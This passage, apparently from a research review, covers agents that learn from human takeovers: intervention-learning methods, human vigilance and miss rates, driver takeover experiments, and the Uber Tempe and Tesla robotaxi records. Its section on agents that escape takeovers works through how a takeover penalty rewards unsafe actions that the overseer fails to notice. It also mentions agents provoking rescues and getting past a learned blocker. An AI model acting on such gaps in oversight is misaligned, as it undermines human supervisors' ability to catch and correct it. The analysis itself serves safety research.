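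One remedy is to check corrections against a second source of information. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, combine corrections with a rough reward, such as a penalty for crashing. A person reviews recorded stretches of the agent's behaviour and may name a better action for a state where the agent went wrong. The agent first learns to rate the person's action above all others by a fixed margin. It then also trains on the reward, which can outweigh a correction that leads to poor results. The person corrects at most 1 per cent of the agent's steps.

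Jiang and colleagues imitated an unreliable person by replacing some of a simulated labeller's corrections with random actions, in a highway simulator and two Atari games. Performance held up when fewer than a quarter of the corrections were random. When half were random, the agents did significantly better than the labellers that had trained them. In a small trial with real people and 500 corrections, an agent that used both sources crashed in 22 per cent of highway drives, compared with 41 per cent for an agent that only imitated the corrections.

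Random errors are relatively easy to overcome because they don't all push the agent in the same direction. Jiang and colleagues also tried labellers that were consistently weaker, and their method still outperformed them in most cases. It can do this only where the reward reflects the labeller's mistake. If the labeller habitually follows other cars too closely and the reward covers only crashes, neither the corrections nor the reward discourages the habit until it causes a crash. The labeller also makes the corrections afterwards, from recordings, so this method does not protect anyone while the agent is training.

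RLIF, which Luo and colleagues published in 2024, goes further and ignores what the human does after taking over. The agent receives −1 for a takeover and 0 otherwise, so it learns to avoid takeovers. A clumsy correction then doesn't distort what the agent learns, provided the human was right to intervene. Of the two error rates, a high ε no longer degrades the data, but the agent's learning depends entirely on whether and when the human takes over.

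### When avoiding takeovers is not enough

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) examines what an agent can learn by trying to avoid interventions. Let φ(s,a) be the chance that the overseer takes over when the agent chooses action a in state s. The agent looks for a policy that minimizes the average of φ over the states and actions it encounters. Many policies may achieve the same minimum, and the takeovers provide no basis for choosing among them.

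The number of policies that avoid takeovers depends on when the overseer steps in. If the overseer takes over whenever the agent departs from the single best action, only the best policy avoids takeovers. If the overseer steps in only for one particular blunder, nearly every policy can avoid them, including useless ones. Pronovost and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated spacecraft that has to land. Their overseer, a program, took over when the craft descended too fast near the ground. The agent trained with RLIF learned to avoid takeovers by staying away from the ground, so it never landed.

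Their own method, RIFT, starts from a policy that can already partly perform the task, such as one trained to imitate demonstrations. It penalizes takeovers and, more lightly, any departure from that policy. There are many ways to avoid a takeover, and the second penalty steers the agent toward one that resembles an attempt to land.

Pronovost and colleagues then delayed every takeover by a fixed number of steps and measured how often the trained agent landed successfully without supervision.

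| Delay in steps | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 99% |
| 8 | 27% | 100% |
| 20 | 35% | 99% |
| 32 | 1% | 99% |
| 64 | 2% | 99% |

RLIF's figures are uncertain by up to 27 percentage points, so the apparent recovery between 8 and 20 steps is probably noise, but the collapse at 32 steps is clear. RIFT is stable more because of its starting policy than because of any ability to identify which actions caused a takeover. In a further test, the starting policy had learned only to avoid takeovers, and it landed in nearly half of its attempts. Adding RIFT made almost no difference, because that starting policy contained no information beyond what the takeovers provided.

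These delays were also simpler than human ones. Every takeover in a given test came equally late, whereas a person may react quickly to a pedestrian and slowly to a gradual drift. The simulated overseer also mostly judged single actions by their long-run value, an assumption that Teegavarapu and colleagues' data contradict. When they compared six learning methods, the methods ranked in the same order under real people as under a simulated overseer that responded to stalled progress. The ranking under a simulated overseer that judged single actions matched less well. The comparison covered only six methods, and Teegavarapu and colleagues had fitted their simulated overseer to human data, but the result is a reason for caution about tests that use overseers that judge single actions.

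### What a missed danger leaves in the data

When the human misses an error, there is no takeover to learn from. HG-DAgger copies only the steps on which the human drives, so its agent learns nothing from the miss. The other methods treat the absence of a takeover as a sign of good driving. LfDI counts a stretch without a takeover as better than one that ended in a takeover at the same grade. Ren and colleagues keep the recorded path as the training target wherever no takeover follows, so their model would learn to repeat an error that the driver overlooked.

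HACO is especially vulnerable to the overseer's mistakes because it receives no reward or cost signal from the environment. If the overseer misses an unsafe action and the car hits a traffic cone, the program stores the collision as ordinary, tolerated driving unless the overseer then takes over.

Pronovost and colleagues tested missed takeovers by making the simulated overseer randomly ignore a set share of the steps that called for a takeover. When it ignored 99 per cent of them, RIFT's agent still landed 95 per cent of the time, while RLIF's success rate fell from 66 to 20 per cent. False alarms harmed RIFT more. When they were frequent enough to interrupt 99 per cent of otherwise successful landings, its success rate fell to 61 per cent, because each takeover ended the attempt and the agent never saw what came next.

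Misses still matter, because these tests measure what the agent eventually learned, not how many crashes occurred during training. Random misses are also the least harmful kind for learning. If the overseer ignores a dangerous step with probability m, the average penalty shrinks to 1 − m times its full size but still falls on the right actions. If an agent stays in danger for 20 steps and the overseer misses 95 per cent of dangerous steps at random, there is still a 64 per cent chance of a takeover. But a person who never checks a particular mirror misses the same danger every time, so the agent receives no penalty for it.

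### Agents that provoke takeovers

The takeover penalty is meant to stop the agent from provoking rescues. In HACO's test without the penalty, the agent drove straight towards the edge of the road and, with no human to rescue it, completed none of its test drives.

In EGPO the agent collects the environment's reward even while the expert drives, so provoking takeovers can earn it a high total. Peng and colleagues therefore maximize reward subject to a limit on takeovers:

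expected discounted number of takeover steps ≤ C

where C is a number the designers choose. A multiplier λ converts each takeover into a loss of reward. If takeovers exceed the limit, λ rises and they become more expensive. If they stay below it, λ falls. Simple adjustment made λ swing back and forth, so Peng and colleagues also take into account the accumulated excess and how fast it is changing, as a thermostat controller might.

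Teegavarapu and colleagues add a bonus to the human's corrective steps to encourage the agent to explore in that direction. With an ordinary value estimate, most of the bonus would also be added to the value of the step before the takeover. At a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 1 would add 0.99 to the value of the action that got the robot into trouble. They therefore keep two estimates. The first counts only the task reward. The second includes the bonus and guides the agent's choices, but it takes the value of all later steps from the first, so the bonus raises only the value of the corrective action.

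### Agents that escape takeovers

Penalizing takeovers removes the agent's incentive to provoke them but gives it an incentive to keep the overseer from noticing unsafe actions. The penalty depends on what the overseer notices, so an unsafe action that goes unnoticed is penalized no more than a safe one.

Suppose an agent at a junction can either wait or pull out in front of a motorcycle, and it receives a penalty of 1 each time the overseer takes over. If the overseer never takes over when the agent waits, and catches 80 per cent of the unsafe pull-outs, the average penalty is 0 for waiting and 0.8 for pulling out, so training favours waiting. If the motorcycle instead approaches from a side that the overseer never checks, the penalty is 0 for both actions and gives the agent no reason to choose the safe one.

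Two further details can tip the balance towards danger. The overseer may sometimes take over unnecessarily when the agent waits, with probability f, and pulling out may save time, worth g to the agent. With a penalty of c per takeover and a conditional miss probability of m, pulling out is the better choice for the agent when

g > c × (1 − m − f)

If g is 0, this requires m to exceed 1 − f. With c at 1, false alarms on 5 per cent of waits and misses on 98 per cent of pull-outs, the expected penalty is 0.05 for waiting and 0.02 for pulling out. If there are no false alarms but pulling out is worth 0.1, with c still at 1, a miss probability above 0.9 is enough. Raising c helps only if m + f is less than 1, and a very large penalty risks producing the behaviour of HACO's parked car. A separate penalty for collisions would restore the difference between the two actions, but only if some pull-outs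 end in a collision or the program can detect a near miss.

Training removes the errors that the overseer catches and leaves the rest. This raises m, the share of errors the overseer misses, even if the overseer is as vigilant as before and the agent has no notion of deceiving anyone. For example, suppose an agent makes two kinds of error, each once in 1,000 steps, and the overseer misses 5 per cent of the first kind and 80 per cent of the second. At the start, m is 0.425. If training makes the first kind 100 times rarer but only halves the second, m rises to about 0.79. The chance per step that the agent makes an error and the overseer misses it still falls by about half, from 0.00085 to 0.0004.

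None of the experiments described here isolates this incentive. The Road Runner agent that found a way past its learned blocker comes close, but it was also seeking extra points. In another of Pronovost and colleagues' tests, the overseer watched only the spacecraft's horizontal position, and some agents trained with RIFT failed by crashing into the ground, which this overseer could not object to. When the overseer instead missed interventions at random, there was no particular place where the agent could escape notice. Pronovost and colleagues also found that the agent could learn to avoid takeovers even with the penalty set to zero. This happened when the learning program treated each takeover as the true end of the attempt, so that a takeover cut off everything the agent could still have earned, and the agent's success rate collapsed.

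An experiment could isolate the effect by using two simulated overseers with the same average miss rate, one that misses unsafe actions at random and one that always misses the same kind. Each would train agents with and without a takeover penalty. If the incentive matters, the second overseer's agents should take the overlooked kind of action more often with the penalty than without it.

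## Experiments on how often people miss failures and how well they act after takeover

In the experiments with simulated overseers, the researchers chose what share of dangers the overseer missed. A real person's miss rate depends on how long they have been watching, how often the machine fails and what they expect it to do. Psychologists have studied these effects for decades, mostly in people who monitor instruments, search images or sit at the wheel of a partly automated car. Unlike HACO's training records, their experiments give a direct estimate of the conditional miss probability, m, because the experimenter decides when each failure occurs and can count the ones nobody catches. Some driving experiments also recorded what people did after taking control, which is evidence about the action error rate, ε.

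### Monitoring a machine that usually works

Researchers usually trace the study of sustained attention to Norman Mackworth, who in 1948 had volunteers watch a pointer step around a clock face and report the occasional double step. Within half an hour, the volunteers began to miss more double steps. Later researchers found the same decline, called the vigilance decrement, in people who monitor computer networks for intrusions, operate semi-automated trains or control industrial processes. HACO's 50-minute sessions were long enough for this decline to set in, although an overseer who drives a quarter of the time has much more to do than Mackworth's volunteers did.

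In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), forty participants flew a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine caught was constant in some conditions, either high or low, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes in others. After about 20 minutes, participants detected substantially fewer of the routine's failures when its reliability was constant than when it alternated.

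When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. Complacency in this experiment therefore looks more like a choice about where to direct attention than an inability to keep watching. This is encouraging for an overseer whose only job is to watch an agent, but these participants faced repeated failures in short sessions, which is easier than waiting hours for one. A learning agent's reliability also changes during training, which should help keep the overseer alert, but near the end of training that reliability levels off at a high value.

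### When there is little to find

A person monitoring instruments can miss a brief signal by looking away. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that airport screeners and radiologists search an image that stays in front of them until they choose to move on. But they too miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. Participants looked for a target that was present in 50, 10 or 1 per cent of the images. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports the miss rates. Each rate corresponds to m, and multiplying it by the target's frequency gives the joint chance that a target is present and missed.

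| Images with a target | Targets missed | Images with a missed target |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 16% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 30% | 0.3% |

Targets became 50 times rarer from the first row to the last, but missed targets became only about 12 times rarer.

Other researchers have found this low-prevalence effect in searches for letters, cancers in mammograms and hazards on the road, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people may miss 40 per cent or more of targets when at most one image in ten contains one. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Their targets are also rarer than Wolfe's. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox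 and colleagues, 2026) puts the frequency well below 1 per cent in both cancer screening and baggage checks.

The main challenge came from Fleck and Mitroff, who argued that many misses were slips of the hand. Someone who has answered "nothing there" 99 times in a row may press the same key the hundredth time before they can stop. When Fleck and Mitroff let people correct their last answer, they rarely missed rare targets. If this explained the whole effect, the effect would matter little for overseers, who don't press a key for every safe action. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* accepts the explanation only for some circumstances. The effect also occurs in searches of moving displays, which are closer to watching an agent. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* attributes the effect in these searches to how strongly an item must stand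 out before people attend to it, not to people giving up too soon.

The effect is hard to reduce. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including having two people search together and making people answer more slowly. Detection rose only when they inserted bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, between the stretches where targets were rare, and this also increased false alarms. Later attempts have had mixed results. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* presents planted targets as a remedy, but in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* they did no better than having two people screen each image.

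### A safer agent with a less watchful overseer

The same arithmetic applies to a learning agent. In a hypothetical example, the agent at first proposes an unsafe action once in 100 steps, and the overseer misses 5 per cent of these proposals. By the end of training, the agent proposes an unsafe action once in 10,000 steps, but the overseer, who now has little to correct, misses 30 per cent. The chance per step of a missed unsafe proposal falls from 0.01 × 0.05, or 5 in 10,000, to 0.0001 × 0.3, or 3 in 100,000. Misses become only about 17 times rarer, even though the agent makes unsafe proposals 100 times less often.

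The table converts these figures to an hour of training at ten steps a second and adds two variations.

| Situation | Unsafe proposals per hour | Share missed | Misses per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 360 | 5% | 18 |
| End of training, if the overseer stayed as watchful | 3.6 | 5% | 0.18 |
| End of training, with a less watchful overseer | 3.6 | 30% | 1.08 |
| Agent returns to its early error rate | 360 | 30% | 108 |

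A team that measured m only at the start would expect 0.18 misses an hour at the end but get six times as many. The last row also has six times as many misses as the first, with the same agent. That rate would probably not last a full hour, because an overseer who sees several errors a minute should become more watchful again, but even a few minutes of it could do a lot of damage.

A large enough improvement in the agent reduces the number of misses even if the overseer becomes less vigilant. If m, the share of unsafe proposals the overseer misses, starts at 5 per cent, it can rise at most 20-fold, to 100 per cent. So if unsafe proposals become more than 20 times rarer, misses must become rarer too. But lower vigilance can outweigh a smaller improvement. If unsafe proposals become only three times rarer while m rises from 5 to 30 per cent, the number of misses doubles.

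The rise to 30 per cent in this example is about as large as the one Wolfe and colleagues found, but rarity alone doesn't determine m. In the Pong session run by Saunders and colleagues, attempted catastrophes were rarer than the targets in Wolfe's hardest condition, yet the overseer caught them all. At the 95 per cent confidence level, that result is consistent with an m of up to about 2.5 per cent, but not with 30 per cent. A paddle approaching the bottom of the screen is easy to see and takes several frames to get there. Overseers would presumably miss dangers more often if they were harder to recognize.

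### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

People can miss a danger even when they see it. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment on a closed track in Sweden with 106 Volvo employees, none of whom were test drivers or worked on automated driving. Each participant supervised a car that steered itself and followed another car at up to 70 kilometres an hour. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved, revealing an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag about three seconds ahead. At ten steps a second, that is one emergency in 18,000 steps, roughly half the rate of unsafe proposals from the improved agent in the example above.

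In the first experiment, 30 drivers received only brief instructions. Just one steered before the car braked by itself. Over a third of the drivers had looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at some point, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

The other 76 drivers received fuller instructions and a reminder whenever they looked away too long. This time the car neither braked nor warned them. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues later analysed these drivers' reactions in detail and gave the crash counts in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021).

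| Preparation | Obstacle | Drivers | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written manual | Bag | 16 | 5 |
| Classroom training | Car | 15 | 3 |
| Classroom training | Bag | 15 | 4 |
| Classroom training, hands on the wheel | Car | 15 | 5 |
| Classroom training, hands on the wheel | Bag | 15 | 4 |

In all, 21 of the 76 drivers crashed, or 28 per cent. With a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be from about 19 to 39 per cent, and groups of 15 are too small to show which preparation worked best. The classroom training explicitly covered objects in the road that the car would not detect.

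The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road. During the last two seconds, all but one of the 76 drivers looked ahead the whole time. Drivers who crashed mostly said they had not intervened because they had trusted the car or had realized too late that it would not act. On a scale from 1 to 7, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car's ability to handle the situation at 6.2 on average, while the other drivers averaged 3.8. All 21 crashes were among the 46 drivers with high trust. Pipkorn and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome may have influenced these ratings, since drivers gave them after the event.

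Trust matters because a driver who sees an obstacle has to guess what the car will do next. A car three seconds from an obstacle is still safe if it is about to brake, so a driver who expects it to brake waits and loses time they would need to steer. High-trust drivers typically began to steer 1.1 seconds before reaching the obstacle, and low-trust drivers 1.9 seconds before.

HACO's proof represents the overseer's judgement as I(s,a), which depends only on the state and the agent's action. These results suggest that the judgement also depends on the agent's record. The more often an agent has corrected itself in time, the longer a reasonable person will wait for it to do so again. Waiting longer could raise m even if the overseer never looked away.

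Pipkorn and colleagues also cite a 2019 experiment by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues. Some drivers used adaptive cruise control, which normally slows down for the car in front, and others used ordinary cruise control, which doesn't. When the adaptive system failed without warning, its users braked later than the users of ordinary cruise control. Neither group had been controlling the speed themselves, so the difference probably came from what they expected the car to do.

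Expectation doesn't fully explain who crashed, since 25 of the high-trust drivers avoided the obstacle. The drivers who later crashed were looking at the road about 70 per cent of the time shortly before the obstacle first came into view around a bend, compared with 86 per cent for the others. A separate analysis of the same drivers by Tivesten and colleagues found that 70 per cent of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road during the preceding half-hour. Looking at the obstacle in the final seconds was not enough to prevent a crash, and earlier inattention may have delayed the drivers' understanding of what they saw.

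The obstacle was the first failure most of these drivers had met. Earlier studies of automation, including one by Molloy and Parasuraman in 1996, found that people respond very poorly to the first failure after a long faultless period. But experiencing a different kind of failure beforehand may not help much. For the 16 drivers who had only the written manual, the car also drifted into the next lane after 15 minutes. Six didn't correct it, and 15 minutes later five of the 16 hit the bag. Victor and colleagues suggest that experience of one kind of failure doesn't prepare people for another, or that trust recovers within 15 minutes.

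Keeping hands on the wheel didn't reduce crashes or make drivers steer earlier. Holding the wheel may help more when the fault is in the steering. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a study by Llaneras and colleagues in which drivers who ignored visual reminders were required to hold the wheel, and interventions against lane drift were then more successful.

The 21 crashes can be divided between m and ε. From the curves that Pipkorn and colleagues published, seven of the drivers who crashed never touched the wheel, three held it but didn't steer, and 11 steered too late. Ten of the 76 drivers therefore never took over, which gives an m of 13 per cent. Of the 66 who did, 11 crashed anyway, or 17 per cent. If q is the chance of a crash after a takeover, the overall chance of a crash in such an emergency is

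m + (1 − m) × q = 0.13 + 0.87 × 0.17 ≈ 0.28

Counting the late takeovers as misses instead would make m 28 per cent and q zero. Researchers who report a miss rate therefore need to state how late a takeover can be before they count it as a miss.

The 17 per cent is a rate per takeover, while ε is a rate per step. The obstacle was fully in view for at most about 30 steps, so ε must have averaged at least 0.006 over the steps these drivers controlled. That is about 12 times the solo crash rate in the Tianjin simulator experiment. The drivers and tasks differed, so the ratio only roughly indicates how much harder it is to take over in an emergency than to drive normally.

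### How long a takeover takes

Most research on takeovers concerns cars that ask the driver to take control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject. It defines takeover time as the time from the car's request to the driver's first conscious input, such as turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal past 10 per cent of its travel.

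An analysis by Zhang and colleagues of 520 takeover cases found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, but the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. SWOV's *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* reports that the analysis covered 129 studies and stresses how much the results vary. Within studies, a minority of drivers take much longer than average, so a time limit based on the average driver would not give them enough time.

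Even the average takeover time is optimistic for someone overseeing a learning agent, because no alarm sounds when the agent makes a mistake. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving* covered 51 studies and found that alerts were associated with takeover times about 65 per cent shorter. If the alerts caused that difference, takeovers without one would take nearly three times as long. People would presumably spend much of the extra time noticing that something was wrong.

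The reviews disagree about the effects of urgency and traffic. Liang and colleagues conclude that people generally respond faster in urgent situations, but the review of 51 studies associates urgent requests with takeover times 37 per cent longer. That review also links heavier traffic to faster takeovers, but in an experiment by Körber and colleagues that Liang and colleagues describe, heavier traffic increased takeover times from 2.6 to 3.5 seconds among younger drivers with no other task. Researchers define urgency differently and vary several conditions at once, so a training team can't use these averages to predict its own overseer's delay.

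Liang and colleagues hypothesize that takeovers improve as the warning lengthens and then gradually worsen, partly because a very early request can seem like a false alarm. They have not fitted this curve to data. Studies that recommend how much time to give the driver mostly suggest between 5 and 15 seconds. At ten steps a second, that is 50 to 150 steps, whereas the mentor theorems assume an immediate answer.

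### How well people drive after taking over

A driver can start turning the wheel before being in full control of the car. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026), a review of earlier research, distinguishes looking at the road, understanding the situation, intending to act and being able to control the car. These develop at different speeds, and a driver who tells the car they are ready may only be complying with its request. The recommended warning times reflect this. In the studies Liang and colleagues compared, drivers made their first input after an average of about 2.7 seconds, and the recommended time left another 6 seconds after that.

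In the review of 51 studies, shorter takeover times were associated with harder acceleration and braking, less steady lane position and moderately more crashes. Haste may have caused some of these problems, but emergencies also require both fast reactions and hard braking, so the correlation doesn't show that slower takeovers would have been safer.

ε is hard to estimate from this research because researchers have no agreed measure of a good takeover. Liang and colleagues list 38 indicators, from sideways acceleration to heart rate, and they can conflict. A driver who brakes hard may stay far from the obstacle but give everyone in the car a rough ride. ε depends only on failures, and an average braking force or lane position can't be converted into a failure rate.

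Experiments that expose people to the same hazards with and without automation provide the most direct evidence on whether an ordinary error rate still holds after a takeover. In the simulator experiment in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers supervising a car that steered itself began their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later than when they drove manually, with less time left before a collision. When driving manually, most acted ahead of the hazard instead of reacting to it.

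Supervision reduces that anticipation, which is another reason to expect an ordinary driving record to understate ε after a takeover. The delay alone doesn't show by how much, but an experiment could measure the difference by giving drivers control at fixed times before a hazard and comparing their crash rate with that of people who had been driving all along.

### From ordinary drivers to trained overseers

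The error rates in these studies could be too high or too low as estimates for the overseers in the training experiments, because the two groups differ. Victor's drivers knew that they were in an experiment and that the obstacles were soft. Some commented that hitting one would probably not have been dangerous, and two of the five who hit the bag after reading the written manual had deliberately chosen not to intervene. These drivers might have acted on a public road. But the drivers also had test leaders in the car and supervised it for only half an hour. A driver who supervises a car alone for a full working day may do worse.

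A trained overseer knows that the agent is still learning and will make mistakes, so misplaced trust should be a small problem at the start of training. It probably grows as the agent improves, because the overseer's experience increasingly contradicts what they were told. Victor and colleagues similarly suggest that experiencing half an hour of faultless driving may have outweighed their drivers' classroom training. The low-prevalence effect in radiologists and security officers is another reason to doubt that training is enough.

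Experts are more consistent than ordinary users. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, designed a speed controller that learns when ordinary drivers override it, and tested it in a simulator with 43 regular users of driver assistance. They avoided standard methods of learning from interventions because these work well only with consistent experts. They assumed that people intervene too late and too strongly, so their program moves each correction earlier, by up to three seconds of driving, and averages it with the speed the car had planned. Drivers were more satisfied and intervened less often. However, these drivers were correcting a speed they disliked, and the experiment didn't measure how late or excessive interventions are in an emergency.

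The driving results apply least to people who supervise software agents that carry out tasks on a computer. If the agent waits for approval before each action, takeover time hardly matters because the person can take as long as they like. The work then resembles baggage screening, with many harmless items and an occasional dangerous one, so the low-prevalence effect is more relevant. However, miss rates from image searches may be a poor guide to the size of that effect here. A weapon in a suitcase is visible to someone who looks in the right place, but a supervisor may need to know what files contain to tell whether a command deletes the right ones.

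## Records of supervised systems in use

In experiments, researchers count the failures that people had a chance to catch, but nobody does this on public roads or in offices. Evidence from outside the laboratory consists of accident investigations, crash reports that companies file with regulators, and figures that software companies publish about their own customers.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was using the car to test driving software still in development, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software went wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from sensor data, cabin video and phone records in *Collision Between Vehicle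 Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognizes an emergency but holds back braking | Looking down |
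| 1 | Still holds back braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Starts to steer |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking into the car's lane. Its designers had also not accounted for people who cross outside a crosswalk.

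An attentive driver could have seen the pedestrian at least 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car came out of a bend. The NTSB calculated that full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time. That estimate appears cautious, because the NTSB treated the car as keeping its full speed during the 2.1 seconds it needed to stop. At the braking force the police measured, a car doing 43 mph stops in about 21 metres, and the test car was still 21 metres from her roughly 1.1 seconds before impact. The operator looked up at about that moment, too late to react and stop.

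She was streaming a television programme on the phone she had placed at the bottom of the centre console. She spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down there. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road one lap earlier, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes.

The operator had completed at least three weeks of training, which covered pedestrians who cross unexpectedly, and had travelled the route 73 times with the software in control. Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. The NTSB found that inexperience, fatigue and drugs played no part.

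The crash also shows how a takeover log can mislead. The operator's steering switched the software off 0.02 seconds before impact, so a log of who was in control would list the crash under human driving. In the formal scheme, the crash would count towards ε, although she had no time to drive well or badly after taking over.

### How Uber's decisions made a miss likely

The NTSB names the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency among the contributing factors.

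Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road and the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The lone operator occasionally had to look away from the road to use a tablet, and no longer had a colleague who might notice a hazard or see the operator using a phone.

The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking were off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

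Uber's software waited one second after recognizing an emergency, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. The operator was supposed to act during that second, but the car didn't warn her until the second had passed. If the maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, the software was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the impact.

Uber also filmed its operators, which let it check whether they were watching, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. Uber kept records only of checks that found a violation, so it could not calculate how often checks found one. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

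In the theorems, the miss rate, κ, is a property of the human expert, but Uber's decisions affected both the unsafe-proposal rate, p, and the conditional miss probability, m. Its operators said they routinely met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and the software was poorly equipped to predict how those pedestrians would move, which raised p. Removing the second operator and neglecting the cabin recordings probably raised m. The same operator would likely have had a lower κ with a colleague beside her and the Volvo's automatic brakes switched on.

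Uber made both changes before it resumed testing in December 2018. It also installed a camera system that alerts the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. None of these measures requires a more skilful driver. But Uber also limited testing to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. This made the driving easier, so a better safety record would not show how much more watchful the operators had become.

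### Robotaxis with human monitors

Tesla's robotaxis have operated in Austin, Texas, since June 2025. Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) reports that the service began with about a dozen cars, each with a human safety monitor. According to Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ keep crashing despite ‘safety monitors’*, Tesla moved the monitor from the driver's seat to the passenger seat for the launch. A monitor in the passenger seat cannot simply take the wheel, and so may notice a danger but be unable to avert it.

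Fortune (2026) reported five more crashes in December 2025 and January 2026, over a third of the total in Austin. It concluded that, by Tesla's own metrics, human drivers were four times safer. This comparison covers the car and its monitor together, so the same result could come from good software with an inattentive monitor or from poor software with a monitor who catches nearly every mistake.

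Two of the crashes provide evidence about ε, because a person was driving. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes how a monitor asked for help in July 2025 and a remote operator took over, sped up, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence. According to the broadcaster Samaa TV, the car had been standing still when the software failed to move on, so the operator faced no emergency when taking over and then created the danger. A second robotaxi crashed under remote control in January 2026. A safety monitor was behind the wheel both times, according to Engadget.

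The regulator has published descriptions of 17 crashes, including these two. ε is a rate per step of human driving, not a share of crashes, so estimating it would require Tesla to publish how long remote operators drove without crashing.

### Drivers who supervise their own cars

Drivers of private cars use Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), but they must watch the road and take over when necessary. In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began investigating how the system performs in reduced visibility. NHTSA later upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage, and its notice of the upgrade lists nine crashes, one of them fatal.

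According to Transport Topics, the regulator is concerned that the system doesn't properly warn drivers when its cameras have poor visibility. The driver then has to notice the hazard and also realize that the car may not have detected it. Victor and colleagues' track experiment showed that someone who expects the car to react may wait too long to act, even while looking straight at an obstacle.

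Poor visibility can raise both p and m, since glare or fog hampers the driver as well as the cameras. Suppose that visibility is good on 95 per cent of steps, with p at 1 in 10,000 and m at 10 per cent. On the other 5 per cent, p is 20 in 10,000 and m is 50 per cent. The average p is then about 2 in 10,000, and a driver tested at random moments would appear to have an m of 12 per cent. Multiplying these averages gives 2.3 misses per 100,000 steps, but the true figure is about 6, because most unsafe actions occur when the driver is least able to catch them.

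### Why crash counts do not give a miss probability

Calculating m requires dividing the number of unsafe actions that people let through by the total number the system proposed, but crash reports omit those that people caught. Electrek acknowledges that Tesla's monitors prevented an unknown number of crashes. If each of the first 14 reported crashes were a missed unsafe action, m would be 50 per cent if the monitors had averted another 14, and 1 per cent if they had averted another 1,386. Crash reports also omit unsafe actions that nobody noticed but that happened to do no harm.

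Many crashes do not involve an operator failing to catch the system's error. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in automated mode, not counting the death in Tempe. The NTSB reports that another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them and a pedestrian vandalized it in two. In another, the car struck a bent post that stuck out into its lane, and the operator appears to have missed the car's error. In the last, the operator made the error after taking over, steering away from an oncoming vehicle and hitting a parked car. Of the 33 collisions in which another vehicle hit the test car, 25 were rear-end collisions. Some of these may have followed unnecessary braking by the test car, but the totals do not show how many.

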